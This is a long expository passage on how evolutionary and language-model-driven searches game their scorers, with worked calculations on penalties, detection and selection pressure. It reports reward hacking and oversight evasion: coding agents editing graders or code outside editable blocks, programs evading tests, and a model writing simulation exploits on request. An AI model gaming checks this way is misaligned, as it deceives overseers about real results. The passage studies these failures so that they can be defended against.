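If the search needs access to the whole program, the evaluator can set the critical values itself at run time. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) used the task of training a small language model as quickly as possible until its prediction error, the loss, falls to 3.28. The search could modify any part of the training program. The evaluator overrode each candidate's settings for the training data, the test data and the length of the test sequences with its own. It also substituted its own formula for the loss and protected the masks that control which parts of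 the text the model can see. The best evolved program took 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 for the starting program.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed loss formula also blocks legitimate improvements to it. They suggest that a future version could test whether a new formula is equivalent to the old one. Their protections also allowed a program that missed the loss target to rise in the ranking, because the search ranked programs by the time per training step multiplied by the final loss, with lower values being better. For example, a program with 10 percent faster steps and a 5 percent higher loss would move up, although its loss of 3.44 would miss the target.

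A stricter design separates the search from its scorer. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve a *harness*, the software that gives another model its tools and instructions. Each model worked through a fixed harness of its own, while the versions it was improving ran in a separate sandbox. During the search, the models could request scores on 160 validation tasks. The evaluator then froze each model's last version and tested it on 448 other tasks.

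For all nine models, the best validation score so far, averaged over the search, was 0.3 to 7.8 points higher than the final score on the held-out tasks. Some of this gap probably reflects adaptation to the validation tasks and lucky scores, and some may arise because the evaluator froze the last version rather than the best one.

This separation keeps candidates away from the scoring code, but it doesn't correct a flawed scorer. Huang and colleagues used the same language model to judge both sets of tasks, so a harness that had learned to produce answers this judge overrates would keep its advantage on the held-out tasks. A frozen evaluator also keeps any mistakes it started with. If the designer fixes one during a search, as with the missing check on experts, the designer has to rescore the earlier candidates before comparing them with later ones.

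### What agents may do

Agents in the pool game cannot take tokens out of the pool, whatever constitution they follow, because the simulation has no such action. This kind of limit needs neither detection nor a penalty.

Removing an action prevents agents from cheating with it, but also removes its legitimate uses. If agents in the grid game couldn't attack or steal, they wouldn't need the evolved rule against doing so, but they also couldn't defend themselves. In the pool game, removing punishment would reduce measured conflict to zero, but free-riders would go unpunished. Free-riding is legal in that game, and the designer could prevent it by fixing every contribution at 10 tokens, but then the agents would have no decision left to make.

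In the trading game of Niranjani and colleagues, agents exchange goods to meet private goals, and an agent can offer goods that it doesn't have. The simulation could simply refuse such offers. Instead, the evaluator counts them as conflict, which it defines as

conflict = (deceptive proposals + rejections) / all proposals

An honest trader who turns down a bad offer counts against the group as much as a trader who makes a false one. Under one evolved rule, agents reject a proposal only if they lack the requested goods, and otherwise prefer to accept it. The rule lowers measured conflict but discourages agents from refusing trades that would hurt them.

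### Penalties and the feasibility-first rule

Measures like this one usually enter the fitness as a penalty:

fitness = score − R × violation

where R is the weight of the limit. With several limits, the designer subtracts a weighted violation for each. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling technique for constrained optimization* (2023) notes that the weights are hard to choose because the right values usually depend on the problem.

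Suppose that a designer scores the output of groups in the grid game and forbids theft. The search has found three rule sets.

| Rule set | Score | Thefts | Fitness at R = 0.005 | Fitness at R = 0.1 | Fitness at R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents rest every turn | 0.10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agents divide the work well but steal once | 0.50 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| Agents live by stealing | 0.60 | 10 | 0.550 | −0.40 | −9.40 |

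At R = 0.005, the penalty is too small to matter, and the thieves rank first. At R = 1, the idle group ranks first. The search would then copy rules that produce nothing and discard the productive group, even if one small change would have removed that group's only theft. At R = 0.1, the productive group ranks first. It still breaks the limit, so the search may use it as a parent but shouldn't return it as the final result.

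The penalty weight R matters through its effect on the order of the candidates. Below about R = 0.011, the ranking here is the same as without a penalty, and above 0.4 it depends only on the number of thefts. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call these cases underpenalization and overpenalization. The boundaries depend on which candidates are in the population, so a weight that works at the start may fail later. *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2009) likewise argues that the best weight is likely to change because scores and violations both change as the population evolves.

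Deb (1998), in *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms*, demonstrated both errors on the design of a welded beam, a problem with four dimensions and five limits. He ran the algorithm 50 times at each setting. With a weight of 1, 13 runs never found a design that met all the limits, and only three came within 10 percent of the best known value. With large weights, every run found a legal design, but most ended more than 50 percent away from the best value, because the first legal design to appear beat all the illegal ones and its copies filled the population.

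Deb's alternative needs no weight. The search compares candidates in pairs and follows three rules:

1. A candidate that meets all the limits beats one that does not.
2. Between two legal candidates, the one with the better score wins.
3. Between two illegal candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

The rules never compare a score with a violation, so the designer doesn't have to decide how much output would offset a theft. When a population contains no legal candidates, the third rule still guides the search towards legality. The evaluator also doesn't need to calculate scores for illegal candidates, which saves time if the limits can be checked quickly.

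With this rule and a method that preserved variety among the legal designs, 28 of 50 runs came within 1 percent of the best value. In longer runs with added mutation, all 50 came within 0.1 percent. But these searches stored the four dimensions as real numbers, whereas the tests of penalties had used strings of bits. When Deb applied the new rule to strings of bits, no run came within 50 percent of the best value. The rule alone did not prevent the search from getting stuck, so much of the improvement must have come from storing the dimensions as real numbers.

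### Stochastic ranking

The feasibility-first rule puts the idle group at the top of the table above, just as R = 1 does. Runarsson and Yao regard this treatment of illegal candidates as roughly equivalent to overpenalization. If the legal solutions lie in separate regions, a search may have to pass through illegal ones to get from one region to another. Their method, stochastic ranking, therefore lets the score decide some of the comparisons:

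1. Put the candidates in a random order.
2. Go through the list and compare each candidate with the next.
3. If both are legal, compare their scores. Otherwise, compare their scores with probability P and their violations with probability 1 − P.
4. Swap the two if they are in the wrong order.
5. Repeat until a complete pass makes no swaps or the number of passes reaches its limit.

At P = 0, legal candidates always beat illegal ones, and at P = 1 the limits have no effect. Runarsson and Yao tested the method on 13 mathematical problems with 30 runs each. P = 0.45 worked well overall. P = 0 gave worse results on six problems, including one whose legal region consisted of separate spheres, and about the same on the other seven. Raising P from 0.45 to 0.475 improved most results, but on one problem only 6 of the 30 runs found a legal solution. The method replaces a problem-specific weight with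 a probability that works for many problems, but the safe range for this probability is narrow.

Stochastic ranking is less suitable for limits on cheating than for engineering limits. When the score decides a comparison, the size of the violation doesn't matter. At P = 0.45, the group that lives by stealing and the group that steals once each beat the idle group in 45 percent of direct comparisons. The method also assumes that the evaluator measures every violation correctly. An evaluator can calculate the stress in a beam, but it may not record anything that reveals a cheat.

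### Detection and deterrence

Suppose that cheating brings a gain g, that the evaluator detects it with probability q, and that a detected cheat pays a fine F but keeps the gain. Then

expected benefit of cheating = g − q × F

An agent loses more than it gains from cheating, on average, if the fine exceeds g/q, where g is the gain from cheating and q is the chance of being caught. In the six-agent pool, an agent gains 7.5 tokens by keeping all its tokens for one round. If detection is certain, any fine above 7.5 tokens is enough. If the evaluator catches one case in four, the fine has to exceed 30 tokens. If it catches one in ten, the fine has to exceed 75 tokens, which is five rounds' income in a group where everyone contributes.

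This condition concerns average payoffs, but a search often copies the candidates with the highest scores, so a fine that would deter an agent that maximizes its average payoff can fail to remove cheating from a search. With a detection probability of 0.25 and a fine of 40 tokens, cheating loses 2.5 tokens on average. If the evaluator scores each candidate on a single round, three out of four cheats go undetected and outrank every honest candidate. If it averages ten rounds, about 24 percent of the cheats are caught at most once and still come out ahead.

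The detection rate also changes during the search, because selection favors the violations that the check misses. Suppose 10 percent of a large population cheat at the start. Nine in ten of these cheats use an obvious method that the evaluator detects with probability 0.9, and the rest use a hidden method that it detects with probability 0.1. A designer who tests the check at this point finds that it catches 82 percent of cheating. With a fine of 20 tokens, the expected penalty is 16.4 tokens, more than twice the gain of 7.5 tokens.

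But this average combines two very different payoffs. If honest agents get 15 tokens, obvious cheats get 15 + 7.5 − 18 = 4.5 on average and hidden cheats get 15 + 7.5 − 2 = 20.5. If each type reproduces in proportion to its payoff and these payoffs stay fixed, the population changes as follows.

| Generation | Cheats in the population | Probability of detecting a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 82% |
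| 1 | 4% | 63% |
| 2 | 3% | 34% |
| 3 | 3% | 17% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 10% |
| 15 | 55% | 10% |

The fine seems to work for the first two generations because obvious cheats die out faster than hidden ones spread. By the time cheating increases again, the evaluator detects only one case in ten. Deterring the hidden method from the start would have required a fine above 7.5/0.1 = 75 tokens, and mutation may later produce a method that is even harder to detect.

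A higher fine also takes more from honest agents who are fined by mistake. If the evaluator fines honest agents in 5 percent of rounds, a fine of 75 tokens costs them 3.75 tokens per round on average, a quarter of their income. Improving the check instead of raising the fine avoids this loss, but selection then favors whatever cheating the improved check misses. The designer can monitor this problem with a second check that never affects fitness. Because agents gain no fitness by evading the second check, its detection rate should fall more slowly than the first's, unless both miss the same kinds of cheating.

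### Checks before reproduction

In an evolutionary search, a program that cheats successfully becomes a parent, and its descendants can take over the population. Some systems therefore check each candidate before it can reproduce. In Vesper, the system presented in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), a separate language-model agent reads each program's code after the evaluator has scored it and judges whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs that fail this check cannot become parents.

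Vesper was tested on placing 26 circles in a unit square without overlap so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Every search had the same budget of 40 million tokens, the units of text that a language model processes, and each condition had two runs. In some conditions, the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts.

| Model that wrote the programs | Database | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
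|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the check, the stronger model's searches produced programs with scores above 10 billion, although the best valid score was about 2.636. The weaker model's searches produced no impossible scores. This suggests that the stronger model cheated more in this task, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The stronger model needed no explicit instruction to cheat, since the search rewarded any program that scored well.

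Ishibashi and colleagues write that the check improved the stronger model's results, but the published scores don't show this. With the check, the best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other. The researchers afterwards removed the impossible scores obtained without the check by discarding everything above 3. This simple upper bound was enough to identify the obvious cheats in the final results, but it would have missed a cheat that raised the score only from 2.60 to 2.65. Few problems in which agents cooperate have such a bound.

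The check also used part of the budget. With the stronger model, searches with the check tested about a quarter fewer programs. With the weaker model, the check found nothing to reject and scores were lower, which Ishibashi and colleagues attribute to the lost search time. However, these searches tested only 3 to 8 percent fewer programs, so chance may explain much of the drop in scores. The experiment doesn't show how many cheats the check missed or how many legitimate programs it rejected. The checking agent always ran on the weaker model, even when judging programs written by the stronger one.

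Strict checks can discard useful candidates. ShinkaEvolve allows only correct programs to become parents, while OpenEvolve has no such requirement. When Cheng and colleagues added a repair step to OpenEvolve, it turned one program that had exceeded its 600-second limit into a version that ran in 2.6 seconds and was the best of its run. They recommend giving invalid programs a low score instead of discarding them. This is sensible for a program that is too slow or contains a syntax error, but a program that exploits the scoring is a worse parent because its descendants are likely to inherit the exploit.

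Noise makes such filters less reliable. GEPA first tests each new program on a few cases and continues with it only if it does better than its parent. In a network simulation with random starting times, this test rejected 89 to 97 percent of proposals, and Cheng and colleagues warn that noisy comparisons can eliminate valid proposals.

If a candidate has to pass several stages, the score for each stage also has to be set carefully. In the constitution search for the pool game, a rule list gets 0.31 for being well formed, just above the 0.30 it needs to enter a full simulation. Groups without any rules averaged 0.336. If the first-stage score had been much higher, a constitution whose simulation timed out could have outranked one that worked.

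### Punishment by other agents

Agents can also enforce a limit themselves. In the pool game of Niranjani and colleagues, an agent can spend one to three tokens per round on punishment, and each token removes three from the target. The evolved rule limits this spending to one token per round.

Suppose one of six agents keeps all its tokens while the other five contribute everything. The table gives the payoffs after punishment, which is counted in the same round for simplicity.

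| Number of punishers | Free-rider | Contributor who punishes | Contributor who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5 | – | 12.5 |
| 1 | 19.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 11.5 | – |

The free-rider would get 15 tokens if it contributed, and it gains 7.5 more by free-riding. Each punisher takes away 3 tokens, so free-riding is still profitable with two punishers but not with three. A single punisher could take away the same 9 tokens by spending three, but the evolved rule doesn't allow this.

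Three punishers are enough to deter an agent that compares its own options, but not to stop free-riding from spreading under competitive selection within the group. With three punishers, the free-rider still gets more than any contributor. It gets the least only when there are four. The ranking matters in the pool game because the Overseer removes the poorest agent. If only one agent punishes, it becomes the poorest and is removed first.

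The evolved rule has two further weaknesses. It punishes every shortfall equally, so an agent that has decided to hold back one token does better to hold back all ten. A single punisher removes 3 tokens whether the agent keeps one token, which gains it 0.75, or all ten, which gains it 7.5. The rule also fails if two agents free-ride at once. The four remaining contributors can remove only 12 tokens in total, or 6 from each free-rider if they divide the punishment equally, which is less than the 7.5 that each free-rider gains.

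Punishers pay for a benefit that everyone shares. If punishment persuades the free-rider to contribute again, each of the other five gets 15 tokens per round instead of 12.5, whether or not it helped to punish. A punisher can still profit if the free-rider would not have changed without that punisher's token, since it pays 1 token and then gains 2.5 in every later round. But a contributor who left the punishing to others gains the same 2.5 without paying. Under competitive selection, such contributors become more common relative to punishers whenever there is someone to punish.

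When nobody free-rides, punishers and other contributors all get 15 tokens, so selection doesn't preserve the willingness to punish. It can disappear by chance, and the next free-rider may then meet fewer than three punishers. Agents could also punish contributors who don't punish, but this costs the agents who do it tokens too. An automatic fine collected by the simulation avoids this problem if the simulation can observe the violation.

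In shared-rule search, every agent follows the same text, so none can undercut the punishers by leaving punishment to others. But each token spent on punishment still destroys four tokens of the group's wealth, one from the punisher and three from the target, and counts as conflict in the score. The group therefore loses least when the threat of punishment is enough to prevent cheating.

This seems to have happened in the experiment. Groups under the evolved rules had a productivity of 0.744, which contributes 0.372 to the stability score, and survival adds 0.1. The total of 0.472 equals the published average, so almost nothing was subtracted for conflict. The agents must have spent less than half a percent of their tokens on punishment. Niranjani and colleagues consider punishment a major reason for the evolved rules' advantage, but the first rule already told every agent to contribute everything.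 To find out whether the threat made a difference, they would have had to compare the rules with and without punishment, using an agent that had a reason to keep its tokens.

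## How evolved strategies game their objectives and limits

Selection favors strategies that exploit loopholes, such as the data-transfer program that left out part of the data, even when they are rare and the score is mostly accurate. Two calculations show why.

### Selecting on a flawed measure

Suppose that a candidate's measured score has two parts:

score = quality + error

Quality is what the designer cares about. Let quality and error be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the two enter the sum in the same way, each accounts on average for half of any given score, including the winner's. With unequal variances, the expected share of error in a candidate's lead over the average is

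variance of error / (variance of quality + variance of error)

In this example, the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.55 points above the average, with quality and error contributing 1.77 points each. A search that measured quality directly would have found a candidate with a quality of 2.51. Testing 10,000 candidates raises the lead to 5.45 points, half of which is still error. More search improves the winner, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its quality.

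Random noise causes the same bias, but rerunning the same candidate corrects it. Rerunning doesn't correct an error that comes from a flaw in the measure, such as a missing check, because that error is the same in every run.

Exploits also tend to be rarer and larger than ordinary errors. For example, one candidate in 100 might carry an exploit that adds 10 points to its score without changing its quality.

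| Candidates tested | Winner's average quality without the exploit | Winner's average quality with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.06 |

A search that tests ten candidates usually misses the exploit, but one that tests 100 has a 63 percent chance of finding it. A candidate with the exploit wins almost regardless of its quality, so the larger search returns a worse candidate on average.

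### How an exploit spreads

In an evolutionary search the winner also reproduces. If an exploit doubles its carriers' offspring and one candidate in 100 has it, the carriers' share after t generations is

2^t / (2^t + 99)

Carriers of the exploit make up 24 percent of candidates after five generations, 56 percent after seven and 91 percent after ten. If honest candidates score 1 and carriers score 2, the average score rises from 1.01 to 1.56 in the first seven generations, which looks like progress on a graph although no candidate has become any better.

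A new exploit can still die out by chance while it is rare. In the Moran process, a single newcomer with twice the fitness of the other 99 agents has a one-half probability of taking over. But if mutation produces the exploit on five separate occasions, the chance that it takes over at least once is 97 percent.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, add that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended solution. In one of their examples, which is not a case of cheating, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, expecting them to steer by small corrections. Many robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning worked for a wide range of connection weights, while the expected steering required a delicate balance, so mutation found spinning far more easily. Mutation likewise finds a loophole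 more easily when many different programs can trigger it.

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. Such a collection is good evidence of what kinds of gaming occur, but not of how often.

### Gaming the measure

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that scored well by falling over. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the timing began.

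Changing an objective to close one loophole can open another. To evolve jumping, Peter Krcah scored creatures by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some creatures became tall towers that never moved. Krcah then measured the height of the block that had started closest to the ground. Creatures evolved with a heavy head on a long pole, and they toppled head first to swing the foot of the pole into the air. They scored nearly ten times as high as before without jumping. Both measures recorded height, which only sometimes indicates jumping.

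Tests for software have similar gaps. GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs, preferentially selects programs that pass more tests. When one set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order, the search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. When another evaluator limited processor time, evolution produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

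In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which the evaluator gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Unlike the exploit in the calculation above, this one gave the program that used it no advantage over the others, because all the scores were the same and selection had no differences to act on. The researchers discovered the problem when they read the programs and found that they were still broken. According to Lehman and colleagues, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behavior eventually solved the problem in all of these GenProg cases.

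Users of AlphaEvolve have had the same problem in mathematics. Terence Tao, who co-wrote *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, described in 2025 a search for polygons in which every corner is equally far from four others. The evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by no more than a tiny rounding error. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points almost on top of each other, which made the differences small enough to pass. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or cautious bounds where that is impossible, and warns that designing an evaluator without such loopholes takes considerable work.

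### One missing check, two failures

Two failures in 2026 show how easily exploits can arise. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it reads in a memory called the KV cache. The cache becomes very large for long texts, so an eviction policy decides which entries to discard. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for policies that discard most of the cache while the model still answers questions about the text correctly.

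Two of four runs in one series produced policies with a reported score of 95.6, close to the 95.7 of a model that keeps its whole cache. Both policies had discarded nothing, because a mutation had removed the step that cuts the list of entries to the permitted length, and the evaluator never checked that length. Poudel and colleagues restored the step and tested both policies again with 88 percent of the cache discarded. One scored 68.2, within the range of 42.2 to 70.6 for five existing methods, and the other scored 27.0, below all five. The team's best policy scored 84.6.

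The second failure occurred in a longer search of 1,500 iterations. By iteration 1,073, the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7, close to the team's best. By iteration 1,264, a program that again kept the whole cache had replaced it as the top scorer, with 95.6. The search discarded the legitimate policy, and the researchers could report it only because they went back through the records.

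This time, the language model had changed code outside the block marked as editable. The markers had no effect because the version of OpenEvolve used here applied patches anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt did not mention that part of the file was off limits. Code outside a marked block is safe only if the software rejects patches to it. The constitution searches also used OpenEvolve, so if their version had the same gap, the markers alone did not protect the rest of the file.

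Poudel and colleagues trace both failures to the same unchecked requirement. Their evaluator now rejects any policy that returns the wrong number of entries, and they propose that OpenEvolve refuse patches outside the block. The original edit may have been an ordinary coding mistake. A search that tries hundreds of edits will make many mistakes, and it keeps those that raise the score.

### Gaming the simulator

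Strategies can also exploit errors in the simulated world. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have so few cells that parts of them sank into the ground between time steps. The simulator then pushed those parts out, and the robots used the extra energy to move. The researchers raised the minimum size, changed how the simulator calculated the time step and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

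In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, scoring programs higher for lower mechanical stress. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious because the problem was difficult. The programs applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number became zero and the simulator recorded no stress for a landing that would have been disastrous in reality.

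William Punch and a group of physicists had less success with repairs when they searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results violated another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

### Gaming the test conditions

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, programs that copy themselves and compete for space. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so replicated faster. To study another effect in isolation, Ofria wanted to stop mutations from raising the replication rate. After every mutation, the system paused, measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent.

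Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. These organisms seemed harmless in the test and replicated quickly outside it. They did not need to understand the test, because the deletions removed mutants that replicated fast on those inputs and spared the rest.

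Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but organisms evolved that performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50 percent chance of passing a single test, and afterwards it still gains speed whenever it performs the task. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the normal environment, instead of relying on a separate test, and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

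Evolved strategies can exploit a pattern in the test instead of learning the task. In an experiment by Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, neural networks were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Food and poison always alternated, so networks evolved that ignored almost all information about the objects and reversed their last response. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

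When a search always uses the same tasks, the tasks become such a pattern. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved the software around language-model agents that write code. The code had to pass functional tests and withstand a known attack. The search used 30 tasks, and the researchers tested the evolved versions on 30 others with unfamiliar types of flaw. The table shows the increase in the share of attacks blocked, in percentage points, over the starting version.

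| Method and objective | Gain on the search tasks | Gain on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-harness, function only | +3.3 | −3.4 |
| Meta-harness, security only | +13.3 | +3.3 |
| Meta-harness, both | +16.6 | +3.3 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, both | +20.0 | 0 |
| Harmony Harness, both | +36.6 | +20.0 |

One task is worth 3.3 points, so each of the two small gains on unfamiliar tasks amounts to a single task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier method for evolving coding agents, repeatedly produced versions that had built-in assumptions about the search tasks. One version treated every flaw as the same kind of memory error. This was right often enough during the search for the version to survive, but it could not help with other flaws.

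Harmony Harness includes a step that looks for such assumptions and replaces them with general procedures or files them separately. Yu and colleagues say this step is why similar shortcuts didn't appear in their own runs. But their system also plans a separate workflow for each task, and this planning accounted for much of the improvement on new tasks in their comparisons. Harmony Harness still lost almost half of its security gain when the flaws were unfamiliar.

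### A perfect security score

With one variant of the same system, all 30 programs worked and blocked their attacks, compared with 46.7 percent for the starting version. In this variant, the language model that proposed changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the search accepted any new version that passed at least as many functional tests as before.

Yu and colleagues examined what the winning version had done and found that its code was not secure. Every test had really run, and no language model judged the results. The researchers had isolated the tests from the network and restored the scoring files after every edit. They blame the acceptance rule, which relied on tasks whose results the model could read. They do not explain how insecure code withstood the attacks, so the case is clear evidence that the score was wrong but weaker evidence about why.

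Their remedy is to judge security on tasks not used in the search. They do the same for their own system, basing their conclusions on the held-out tests rather than on its 93.3 percent security score on the search tasks.

In a separate test, the researchers switched off the isolation and file restoration. The agent then edited the grader and reported 100 percent on every measure. This test shows what the protections prevent, but it differs as evidence from the perfect score that arose with all of them in place.

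### Gaming other agents

In competitive selection, a strategy can win by making its opponents fail. In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, chose squares extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. The network won many games this way without having to play well. Its advantage depended on how its opponents stored the board and would have disappeared against a program that listed only the occupied squares.

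Signals can also mislead other agents. In the experiments with robots that searched for food, Lehman and colleagues report that some robots under competitive conditions still switched on their blue light after finding food, but then drove behind it, where others could not see the light. A researcher who only recorded whether the robots lit up near food would have counted them as honest. Whether this is gaming depends on the purpose of the experiment. The robots did what individual selection rewarded, but their behavior would have made lighting up near food a poor measure of communication.

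Agents that learn by trial and error, instead of evolving, can find similar strategies. In the AI Economist, a simulated economy that Stephan Zheng and colleagues presented in 2020, agents work and trade while a planner sets the taxes. The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes, which reduced their total tax. This works if the tax rate falls over some range of income. Suppose the rate is 50 percent on the first 10 coins in each period and 10 percent on the rest. An agent that earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 10 in tax. An agent that earns 20 in one period and nothing in the other pays only 6. The strategy breaks no rules, and taxing average income over several periods would remove the advantage.

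### Five requested exploits in Cleanup

Gallego tested whether a language model could cheat in Cleanup, a social dilemma game in which agents must clean a river so that apples can grow. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyze the simulation and write programs that would cheat, and it produced five exploits without further guidance. In each test, one agent ran an exploit and the other nine ran an ordinary program.

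All five passed the automatic checks on the code and a short trial run. The checks blocked dangerous operations, such as access to files or the network, but they could not tell a program that reads the game's state from one that changes it. The table shows the cheating agent's reward with two kinds of partners. Simple partners walk to the nearest apple and never clean, while optimized partners also clean the river.

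| Type of exploit | Reward with simple partners | Reward with optimized partners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 104 |
| Moves the agent straight to apples | 34 | 1,000 |
| Puts the other agents out of action | 103 | 103 |
| Removes waste from the river | 765 | 765 |
| Makes apples appear | 999 | 999 |
| Combination | 1,000 | 1,000 |

An agent can collect at most one apple per step, so the highest possible reward in a 1,000-step episode is 1,000. With simple partners, this is 59 times the honest reward, but the multiple is so large mainly because an honest agent gets only 17. With optimized partners, it is 9.6 times the honest reward.

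The first two exploits depend on the partners' cooperation. Moving straight to apples achieves little if nobody cleans, because few apples grow. When its partners clean, the cheating agent reaches the maximum by free-riding on their work. It gains nothing by disabling them, because the river then fills with waste.

The exploits that remove waste or create apples also help the other agents. When the cheating agent made apples appear among simple partners, efficiency was 5.99, compared with an average of 2.75 in the best honest condition of the main experiments. Sustainability was also higher, at 500.5 compared with 432.6. An efficiency of 5.99 means an average reward of 599 per agent, so the nine partners must have received about 555 each.

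A search for total welfare would therefore have ranked this exploit above every honest strategy. It could also spread under competitive selection, because the cheating agent still got far more than its partners. The social metrics measure only the outcome, and in these figures the exploit is hard to tell from excellent cooperation. A check on the game's rules could catch it, for example by testing whether apples appeared while the river was too dirty for them to grow.

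Gallego lists three fixes: giving programs a read-only copy of the state, checking whether the state has changed between steps, and running each program in a separate process. These would block the route that all five exploits used, but Gallego considers it an open problem to give programs enough access for complex coordination without enabling cheating.

### Searches with no request to cheat

The programs in Gallego's main experiments had the same access to the simulation, but Gallego found no evidence that any of them used it to cheat. The models' prompts asked for high rewards and presented the state of the game as something to read. The models apparently did not propose exploiting this access unless someone asked them to.

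In the later study, where a coding agent redesigned the whole procedure for writing programs, Gallego checked the final versions from all 12 runs for fixed sequences of actions, interference with the random numbers, access to hidden information and settings fitted to particular starting conditions, and found none. In the closest case, a coding agent wrote such detailed examples that the other model practically copied them. This lowered the score because the copied programs did badly under other starting conditions.

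Twelve clean runs are encouraging, but they don't rule out a fairly high rate of exploits. If 22 percent of such runs produced an exploit, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 12. The inspection also covered only the final versions, and one person reading code can miss a subtle exploit.

Longer searches are also more likely to find exploits. If one proposal in 1,000 contains an exploit that raises the score, a search with three revisions, as in Gallego's first study, has a 0.3 percent chance of encountering one, while a search with 1,500 proposals has a 78 percent chance. Poudel and colleagues saw their second failure only after more than 1,000 iterations, so the results of short searches are weak evidence of what longer ones would produce.

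The recent cases also differ in how the exploit came about and in whether several agents interacted.

| Case | Origin | Several interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Points placed almost on top of each other | Arose in search | No |
| Cache policies that discarded nothing | Arose in search | No |
| Assumptions fitted to the search tasks | Arose in search | No |
| Perfect security score | Arose in search | No |
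| Edited grader | Appeared when researchers removed the protections | No |
| Income shifted between tax periods | Arose in learning | Yes |
| Five exploits in Cleanup | Requested | Yes |

None of the recent exploits that arose in evolutionary search involved several interacting agents. The older tournament and robot examples show that exploits can evolve among interacting agents, but neither involved language models. The nearest example for groups of language-model agents is the evolved trading rule that lowered measured conflict by discouraging refusals. The rule needed no access to the simulation's code.

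## Cooperation evolved among simple programs

Strategies encoded as lookup tables, pairs of probabilities or random machine code often evolve to cooperate when they compete for their own payoff, but the cooperation tends to break down again. Because these strategies contain no knowledge of human cooperation, it is easier to tell how much of the result comes from selection than in a search that uses a language model, which brings such knowledge with it.

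### Tit for tat and its successors

*Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) explains that tit for tat did so well in Axelrod's tournaments because it never defects first, answers a defection at once and forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. It can't outscore any partner, but two tit-for-tat players do very well together, and a constant defector gains little against tit for tat.

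The strategy works only if partners stay together. Brembs describes a model in which defectors leave a partner that stops cooperating and look for a new one. If the search is short enough, cooperation is never stable, no matter how long partnerships usually last.

Tit for tat also does poorly when players make mistakes. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one defects by accident. The other copies that defection in the next round, while the first cooperates again, and they then take turns defecting. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Another mistake can restore cooperation or leave both players defecting for 1 point each per round. Over a very long game, the four combinations of moves occur equally often and the average falls to 2.25, even if mistakes are rare.

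In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated a population in which mistakes were unavoidable. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another of cooperating after the partner defected. As Brembs recounts, they started with 99 random strategies and one close to tit for tat, all equally common, and let each grow in proportion to its payoff. At first, strategies close to constant defection spread by exploiting those that cooperated too readily. Once the exploited strategies had almost disappeared, the defectors mostly met each other and got low payoffs. The few tit-for-tat players still did well with each other and took over, and then a more forgiving strategy replaced them.

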